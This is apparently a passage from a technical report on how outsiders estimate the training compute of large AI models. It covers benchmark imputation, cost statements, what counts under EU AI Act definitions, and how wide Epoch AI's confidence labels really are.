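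A large site can also train several models at once. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time OpenAI took to do the original. The same chips could instead do one run of about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the building would look the same from the outside. According to the blogger alby13 (2026), in *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models*, Musk said on 8 April 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once. One generated images and video, and the other six were versions of Grok with 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters.

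The owner of a site may not use all of it. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of the first Colossus site and part of the second for $1.25 billion a month. According to a Russian news report, *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026), the two companies have since signed and amended further contracts, which would raise the payments to about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic expects to have the full capacity by December. Google was also due to start renting 110,000 of SpaceX's chips in October, according to Epoch AI. An estimate for Grok 5 that counted every chip at Colossus 2 could therefore include chips that were training or running Anthropic's Claude.

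## Estimates from benchmark scores, cost statements and comparison with other models

When a developer reveals neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, outsiders can still estimate its training compute from its scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks. These scores are some evidence of compute because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI used this method, called benchmark imputation, for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others.

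### How benchmark imputation works

Epoch AI collects benchmark scores for models whose compute it already knows and for models whose compute it wants to estimate. The benchmarks include MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. For each benchmark, Epoch AI plots the known models' scores against their compute and fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flattens near the lowest and highest scores. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. Each benchmark gives a different estimate, and Epoch AI uses the median.

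How much a small difference in score changes the compute estimate depends on where it falls on the curve. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a curve of this kind to 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by 2.2, after a correction for guessing. On that curve, a score of 75% implies about twice as much compute as a score of 70%, but 95% implies about nine times as much as 90%. Near the top of a benchmark, a few faulty questions could therefore change the estimate by a factor of several.

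The choice of known models matters too. Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that developers keep getting better scores from the same compute. A curve fitted to old models therefore overestimates the compute of new ones. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared technical progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between their first period, which ended in September 2023, and their last, which began in July 2024. Between the midpoints of those periods, that is roughly a factor of 3.5 a year. To limit the problem, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It didn't impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and the result would probably have been too high.

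### The leave-one-out test

Epoch AI tested the method by holding out models with known compute and predicting their compute from the remaining models. For the last three rows of the table, it held out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Hidden model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
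| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama-3 8B (family hidden) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama-3 70B (family hidden) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama-3 405B (family hidden) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The interval is based on only seven predictions of six models, so the 5.0 is rough. Two of the seven predictions, for Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama-3 70B, were above the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, although both models are below it.

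The estimate for Llama-3 405B depended on the comparison models. It rose from 2.6 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP when Epoch AI also removed the two smaller Llama models from the fit, even though Llama-3 405B's scores were the same in both tests.

All six models are open-weight, while most of the models that need imputation are closed. The error may be larger for closed models, because their developers may have better data or training techniques that outsiders don't know about. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency even within companies. Among models from ten major developers, after allowing for compute, release period and developer, those at the 90th percentile turned compute into MMLU-Pro scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If that spread is symmetrical, a curve through the middle would be off by a factor of about six for a model at either percentile.

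That probably overstates the problem for Epoch AI's estimates, which use the median of several benchmarks and a narrower set of comparison models. Some of the apparent differences in efficiency may also come from errors in the compute figures. For the large closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on parameter and token counts estimated by the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledged were very uncertain.

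Estimates of a closed model's training compute can differ widely. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues used 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10^27) FLOP, 62 times Epoch AI's imputed figure of 6.4 × 10^25. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, those ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The imputed figure is about half the low end, and Mertens and colleagues' figure is seven times the high end. The hardware inputs are also estimates, but if they are roughly right, the imputed figure is too low by at least a factor of two.

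Scores can also be used to estimate the least compute a model could have needed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted sigmoids to scores near the top of what models achieve at each level of pre-training compute, rather than to typical scores. Finding the compute at which such a curve reaches a model's score would give roughly the minimum for that model. A minimum is easier to defend than a central estimate, but an inefficient model could have used far more compute.

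### Reasoning models and circular evidence

Epoch AI doesn't impute training compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. These models score higher because they generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which uses more compute per question. A curve fitted to ordinary models would wrongly attribute that gain to training.

The reinforcement learning that produces these models can also raise scores very cheaply. Shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $100,000 was then enough for huge gains. The $1 million was a few percent of what Anthropic had spent on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but an estimate from an ordinary curve of scores against compute would attribute a huge gain to many times more compute. Most leading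 models now reason before they answer, which probably helps explain why Costa found no compute values for closed models released in 2026.

Imputed values also can't serve as evidence of how scores depend on compute. Epoch AI got GPT-4o's figure by assuming that the model lies near the fitted curves, so anyone who plots its scores against that figure will find that it does. Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude imputed values when they study this relationship, and its database has a field for the estimation method, which makes this possible. Also, if the curves are too high or too low, all the estimates based on them will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

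### Cost statements

If a developer mentions what a model cost to train, an outsider can divide that cost by the price of a chip-hour to get the number of chip-hours, and then estimate compute from that number.

Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimates that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. It lists the model at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

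Epoch AI doesn't list its inputs, but plausible ones give almost the same range. Suppose "a few tens of millions" means $30 million to $90 million. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the H100's 16-bit peak speed and 30% to 50% utilization, the two extremes are:

($30 million ÷ $3) × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

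($90 million ÷ $1.50) × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.5 = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The high figure is ten times the low one. The vague wording accounts for a factor of 3, the price for a factor of 2 and utilization for a factor of 1.7. Even with an exact cost, the high figure would be more than three times the low one. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, which separately supports the upper limit.

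Amodei's statement about the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides a check on Epoch AI's imputed figure of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. He wrote that the model cost "a few $10M's to train", declined to give an exact number, and denied rumours that its training had involved a larger or more expensive model. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, the imputed compute would cost about $51 million, which fits his statement. But this is a weak check, because the same wording gave a tenfold range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction and still fall within that range.

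Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, from its known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out chips. The estimate was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, only 10% above the AI Act's threshold. It would fall below the threshold if Mistral paid 20% more per chip-hour than Epoch AI assumed, and would rise if Mistral got a discount.

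A developer's total spending, like its total number of chips, doesn't show how much compute it used to train any one model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. That would pay for about 200 training runs at $50 million each.

### Comparison with other models

Developers occasionally describe a model's compute relative to another's. Inflection, an American AI company, reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Forty percent of Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI instead lists 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, the amount Inflection reported for the earlier Inflection-2. Epoch AI reasoned that the newer model must have used at least as much compute because it scored better on a range of benchmarks.

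That reasoning may be wrong, because better training methods can raise scores without more compute. The adjustment also moves the model from below the 10^25 threshold to exactly on it. Inflection's statement is uncertain too, because the company may have been using an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute. If it assumed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 40% would be 1.0 × 10^25, and both of its statements would be consistent with no increase in compute between its two models.

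Epoch AI had no such ratio for Anthropic's Claude 4 models and reasoned instead from their place in the product line. The table below lists Epoch's Claude entries and the main evidence for each.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores, consistent with a cost remark |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Cost remark |
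| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with Claude Sonnet models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 |

Epoch AI concludes that Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a much narrower range than the entry's "Speculative" label implies. The estimate starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI says probably took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of that model, and Claude Opus 4 is larger than the Sonnet models, so Anthropic almost certainly used more compute for Opus 4 than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI adds that the scale of Opus 4 could be comparable to that of GPT-4.5 or Grok 3.

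The order of the models is the best-supported part of this argument, and researchers can partly check it from outside. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* describes a test of which of two models is larger, and its results for closed models matched the developers' product hierarchies. But the order doesn't show how much more compute one model used than another. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4 is about four times its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nothing Anthropic has published shows that the multiple was four rather than two or eight. Comparisons with other developers' models don't settle it either, because Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 differ by a factor of seven.

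### Models with no figure

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, and eight have no compute figure. They are OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI says only that they probably exceed the threshold. It reasons that OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for training on that scale. For GPT-4.1, it cites better performance than GPT-4.5 and the additional hardware OpenAI had by then.

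Developers of video models have no standard benchmarks to report, so Epoch AI compared Sora and Veo with Meta's Movie Gen, which Meta says took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of Sora and Veo 2, and both OpenAI and Google had ample computing resources, so Epoch AI inferred that they had used more compute. Its study of OpenAI's spending is less definite about a later version, Sora Turbo. The study uses a range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP (10th to 90th percentile), centered on 10^25 on a logarithmic scale.

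Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't confidently rule out that they exceed it. For some, the interval around the estimate includes 10^25 FLOP. For others, Epoch AI has no estimate and suspects a large training run only because of the model's ranking and the developer's resources.

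## What counts as part of the training run

Even a developer with complete training records has to decide which computation to count. Outside estimators have to decide this too, and they often don't say what they chose. Two estimates of the same model can therefore differ because they count different computation, even when both estimators have the facts right.

### Two written definitions

Epoch AI's compute total for each model in its database includes the pre-training of any existing model the developer built on. If a company trained Llama 3.1 405B further with 10^23 FLOP, the total for the new model would be about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it used by Meta. Epoch AI records the further training, called fine-tuning, in a separate column.

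Epoch AI treats training as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way, or if the developer clearly started from a pre-trained model in a distinct phase. Read literally, the second test would classify reinforcement learning as fine-tuning. But when Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.5, it defined training compute as the compute for the final training run, including post-training. Anyone who uses an Epoch AI figure therefore needs to check which stages the figure includes.

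The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses two definitions of training compute. For models without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To determine whether a model has systemic risk, developers must generally count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This follows a recital in the Act that names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

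Both organisations count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sets the same rule in its *Issue Brief*. Chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit could double its FLOP with the same chips in the same time. An analyst who converted everything to 16-bit equivalents would report half that doubled figure.

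### Reinforcement learning

Generating answers for reinforcement learning takes only a forward pass, or about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, while learning from them takes the usual 6. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, use these numbers for small language models that they trained to solve chess puzzles. Their method also runs each answer through a reference model, a fixed copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far from its starting point. This adds another 2 operations:

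Reinforcement learning compute ≈ (2 + 2 + 6) × parameters × tokens

Without a reference model, the multiplier is 8. Counting only the learning step therefore gives 60% of the full amount with a reference model and 75% without one.

Counting only the learning step misses a larger share of the compute if the developer discards most of the answers. If the model learns from one answer in ten, generating answers takes 20 operations per parameter for each token the model learns from, and learning takes 6, so the count would miss 77% of the compute.

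AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case of using more compute to generate training data than to train on it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, estimates that generating each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took 10^11, a ratio of 540 to 1. The study counts both as training compute because the moves were of little use for training any other model.

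These choices hardly affected the totals for older language models. According to Epoch AI, until recently most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B. But they put post-training at about 20% of the total for DeepSeek's R1. Leaving out reinforcement learning would cut the high end of the circulating GPT-5 estimate by two-thirds.

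Estimates from chip-hours can also be wrong because chips are idle more of the time during reinforcement learning than during pre-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. An analyst who assumed 25% utilization when the true figure was 5% would overestimate reinforcement learning compute fivefold.

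### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training material that another model generated. Erben and colleagues point out that using it requires compute for three things: training the model that generates it, running that model, and training the new model on the results. Human-written text requires compute only for the third, which any estimate from parameters and tokens already includes.

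Sources disagree on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding it because a developer can reuse the data for other models, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital names synthetic data generation. The European Commission includes it, even for output the developer discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public material.

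Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. If the generating model has five times as many active parameters as the new model, generating a token takes 10 operations per parameter of the new model, while training on it takes 6. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, generation takes 100 operations per parameter for each token kept. Outsiders rarely know how much a developer discarded.

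Epoch AI has asked whether a small model's compute total should include the training of a larger model that generated its data, but left the question open. The European Commission counts the forward passes that generate the data, but not the larger model's training.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", raises the same issue. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but not the compute used to run it during distillation, so its general rule appears to cover the latter. Erben and colleagues also count running the teacher but not training it. If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the student took 5 × 10^24, adding the teacher's training would make the student's total 11 times as large.

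### Abandoned runs and combined models

The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions of a model because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons people learned, such as compute used for exploratory research. If a developer abandoned a run after 2 × 10^25 FLOP and started again from scratch, it could leave out the first attempt under either rule.

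An outsider might include that attempt by accident, because the choice of estimation method can also determine what counts as the training run. Someone who estimates compute from how long a cluster was busy would probably count both runs, while someone who multiplies parameters by tokens would count only the second.

The same can happen with recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations to the usual 6, so the chips do a third more work. The Forum and the Commission leave this extra work out, but an estimate based on how busy the chips were would include it.

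Combining finished models can change the total by a larger factor. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. The European Commission counts the training of every model whose parameters the developer combined, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because they argue that combining models doesn't necessarily create new capabilities. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide compute.

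### The final run and total research compute

The broadest definition covers all the compute a developer uses while creating a model, including experiments and models it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

Both figures are rough. Press reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share would fall from 10% to 7%. The cost of the final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5 alone, Epoch AI's ranges for chips, training time and price give $130 million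 if every input is at its low end and $1.2 billion if every input is at its high end. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion total.

Denain and Wu later found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
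|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. All three percentages are shares of spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

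Whether we count only the final run or all research compute can change which of two models used more. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025. An expert asked which model took more compute could defend either answer.

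### Accepted methods and the 30% margin

The European Commission accepts estimates based on chips and training time or on a model's design, including the formula 6 × parameters × tokens for large dense models. Developers may use any other method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. A developer that reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have used anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the AI Act's threshold. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter about shortcuts in the calculation, which together must change the total by less than 5%.

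Outsiders would often miss the 30% error target. In one of its examples, the European Commission estimates that a language model took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on the developer's reported 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed 50% utilization. At 30% utilization, which is also within the usual range, the estimate would be about 40% lower.

### One model under three definitions

In an invented example, a developer pre-trained a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 3 trillion of them synthetic. To get the synthetic tokens, the developer had a larger model generate 10 trillion tokens, published none of them, and kept the best 3 trillion. The developer had trained this larger model, which has 500 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens and never released it.

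The new model generated 10 trillion tokens of answers during reinforcement learning and learned from all of them, without a reference model. The developer also used 9 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments and abandoned runs. With these numbers, pre-training and reinforcement learning together make up about a tenth of development compute, similar to the final runs' share of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Pre-training only | Commission's cumulative compute | All development |
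|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) | 9.0 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating answers | 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning from answers | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 6.0 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 1.0 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training the larger model | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) | 6.0 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
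| Experiments and abandoned runs | Assumed | 9.0 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | | **9.0 × 10^24** | **2.7 × 10^25** | **1.8 × 10^26** |

The highest total is about 20 times the lowest, even though every input is known exactly. The Commission's total is three times the pre-training figure, and the AI Act's threshold falls between the two. Suppose an expert was thinking of pre-training and gave a 90% interval of 6 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That interval would contain the total under the first definition but not under the other two, so a calibration question has to state which definition applies.

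## How wide the stated uncertainty is, and what checks exist

The published figure may be wrong even when a question specifies which computation to count, so an organiser needs to know how large the error could be. Epoch AI gives each database entry a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% interval around the recorded value. The interval is a factor of 3 either way for Confident, 10 for Likely and 31 for Speculative. For example, an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP labelled Likely has a 90% interval from 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

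Readers can easily mistake the labels for guarantees. Epoch AI writes in its FAQ that Confident records "are accurate within a factor of 3x", without mentioning that 10% of them should fall outside that range.

### How an entry gets its label

The label depends on how much Epoch AI's staff had to assume. An entry is Confident if the developer reported the figures directly, or reported enough to calculate them without assumptions. It is still Confident if staff had to guess only the utilization, because the usual range of 30% to 50% is well inside a factor of three. Epoch AI gives MedBERT as an example of Likely, because its unreported number format adds more uncertainty than a guess at utilization does. Speculative estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for inputs the developer never reported. Some use leaks or benchmark scores, and others start from statements as vague as "trillions"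 of data points.

Epoch AI gives each entry a single confidence label covering training compute, parameters and dataset size. The label is based on the least certain of these values, excluding any that are blank. If a developer stated its compute exactly but Epoch AI could estimate the dataset size only to within a factor of 20, the entry would still be labeled Speculative.

Compute is often the least certain value, because an estimate from parameters and tokens combines the errors in both. If each input has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the interval for their product is a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7. That is too wide for a Confident rating, so the entry would be rated Likely.

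The labels were originally defined in words. In Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, "Likely" meant that staff had made some assumptions but had most of the key information. Epoch AI then redefined the labels as 90% intervals on 19 June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. The changelog doesn't list any regrading of existing entries, so some older labels may still reflect how many assumptions an estimate needed rather than how wrong it could be.

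### Labels as standard deviations

An interval gives only two points, and most calculations need a whole distribution. The simplest choice is a lognormal error, which means that the error in orders of magnitude follows a normal curve centered on zero. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the center. For a Confident entry:

Standard deviation = log10(3) ÷ 1.645 = 0.29 orders of magnitude

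| Label | 90% interval, either way | High ÷ low | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Chance of being within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 9 | 0.29 | 70% |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 100 | 0.61 | 38% |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 961 | 0.91 | 26% |

On this assumption, even a Confident estimate has a 30% chance of being more than twice or less than half the true figure.

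The lognormal assumption matters most for large errors. Under it, a Confident entry has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being wrong by more than a factor of ten. A Laplace distribution with the same 90% interval has a sharper peak and heavier tails, which raise that chance to 1 in 125. Heavier tails seem more realistic for estimates that rely on a leak, since a false leak could make them wrong by almost any amount.

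The lognormal also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally likely. That doesn't suit the GPT-5 estimate, which assumed a minimum token count, so the true compute is more likely to be above the estimate than below it. The recorded value has to be the median, because the lognormal's mean is higher. For a Speculative entry, the mean is about nine times the median, so averaging possible FLOP totals instead of their logarithms gives a much larger number than the one in the database.

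### Where labels and ranges disagree

For a few models, Epoch AI also gives a specific range, which is much narrower than the label implies. It lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the estimate Speculative. That label implies a factor of 31 either way, or 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, but the stated range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the label were right, the true figure would have only about a 25% chance of falling in the range where Epoch AI says it "probably" is. The top of the label's interval, 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, is also implausible. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, a run that large would need about 1.5 million H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic's whole fleet is the equivalent of only 1.19 million H100s, and that estimate is for December 2025, months after Anthropic released the model.

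The table below converts the stated ranges for three models into standard deviations. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o's range as the 10th to 90th percentile. It gives no probability for the other two ranges, which the table treats as 90% intervals.

| Model | Label on the list | Estimate (FLOP) | Stated range (FLOP) | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Low-precision | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.29 |
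| GPT-4o | Low-precision | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Speculative | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 4 has the least certain label but the narrowest range. If "probably" meant a 70% chance instead of 90%, its standard deviation would be 0.29, still the same as a Confident entry's. The label may describe a guess at the model's parameter count or dataset size rather than its compute. Or Epoch AI may have based the label on how indirect the evidence was and worked out the range separately.

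Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses a different grading scheme from the database. Of the 33 entries, Epoch AI grades 9 as High-precision, 14 as Low-precision and 10 as Speculative, without defining the terms on that page. Most of the High-precision models have known parameter and token counts. The Low-precision group includes every figure that comes from benchmark scores alone. Eight of the ten Speculative models have no figure.

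The grades on the list can't be turned into numerical intervals, because no conversion between them and the database's grades of Confident, Likely and Speculative fits all the cases. Matching the grades in order doesn't pair Low-precision with Speculative, but GPT-4 is Low-precision on the list and Speculative in the database documentation. Pairing those two grades fits the kinds of evidence better, since both include leaks and benchmark scores. But GPT-4o's interval would then run from 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, far wider than the range Epoch AI gives for it.

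### Epoch AI's own checks

According to the older guide, Epoch AI's reviewers had to check that values in new entries weren't "blatantly incorrect", but didn't have to replicate all the work. They had to look more closely at entries from new contributors. They also checked whether a model used much more or less compute than others from the same year. Epoch AI planned periodic spot checks and had a "Wrong" label for entries with known, uncorrected mistakes.

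Comparing an estimate with those for other models from the same year catches gross errors, such as a misplaced exponent. It is less useful for finding an estimate that is three times too high, because training compute varies by far more than that among models from one year. It also flags correct estimates for unusual models and misses wrong estimates that fall within the typical range.

Little is public about more recent checks. The overview page of Epoch AI's current documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025), lists "auditing accuracy" among the processes covered. But Epoch AI's *Database updates* describes only three recurring tasks: adding models, updating citation counts and refreshing the download files.

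Epoch AI uses a language model to classify the number format in which developers trained each model, which is one field relevant to the compute estimates. On a validation set of 192 models, Epoch AI found that 4% of the classifications were wrong. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the compute estimates as a whole, so it is unknown whether 90% of them fall within their stated intervals.

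### Comparisons with developers' figures

The best test would be to compare each estimate with a figure later disclosed by the developer or in a court document. If the labels are accurate, about nine in ten Confident estimates should be within a factor of three of the disclosed figure.

Cases where an outside estimate can be checked against a developer's disclosures are hard to find. For open-weight models, Epoch AI usually works from the developer's own parameter and token counts, so there is no independent estimate to test. For closed models, developers' statements, such as Anthropic's remarks about cost, are mostly too vague to test an estimate against.

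A later disclosure would also have to count the same stages of training as the estimate. A figure for pre-training compute alone wouldn't be a fair test of an estimate that included reinforcement learning. Ul Islam and Zaman gave credit only for a figure that covered "all model stages", which is one reason so few releases qualified.

Even if exact disclosures all fell within their intervals, it would take a long time to tell whether the intervals were accurate or too wide. If the true hit rate were 90%, 20 disclosed figures in a row would fall within their intervals 12% of the time. The chance drops below 5% only at 29 in a row.

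*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) comes closest to an outside audit. It covers 119 models for which both chip-hours and a FLOP total were available. For each model, it divides the chip-hours the FLOP total would take at peak speed by the actual chip-hours, which gives the implied utilization. It flagged 19 models (16%) whose implied utilization was below 10% or above 100%.

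Not all of the 19 had wrong compute figures. Some were fine-tuned models whose FLOP total included the original model's training while their chip-hours didn't. For others, Epoch AI had assumed a different chip speed from the manufacturer's. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a compute figure is right, because if a run's true utilization was 40%, its FLOP total could be four times too low or 2.5 times too high without being flagged. The test can't cover developers that keep their chip-hours private.

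Two reports on small models provide a test of the usual assumption of 30% to 50% utilization. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose developers used up to 512 chips for about 23 days in the main training phase and measured an average utilization of about 21%. An outsider who knew only the type and number of chips and the training time would have estimated between 9.5 × 10^22 and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1.7 to 2.8 times the developers' total of 5.7 × 10^22 for all phases. Part of that error comes from assuming that all 512 chips ran throughout.

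The error goes the other way in *Thomson* (2026). Its larger model took about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, and the developers estimate its compute at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 65% of what the chips could have done at peak speed. Assuming 30% utilization would underestimate the compute by a factor of 2.2. This is a less direct test, because the developers measured utilization on a smaller model and applied the results to the larger one.

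Both errors are within the factor of three that a Confident label allows, though *EngGPT2* comes close to the limit. Utilization in later training also differed greatly between the two models. It was 56% in one reinforcement learning stage for *Thomson*, while the post-training figures in *EngGPT2* imply about 8%. A single assumed utilization for the whole run will become less reliable as developers spend more of their compute on these stages.

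### Rival estimates

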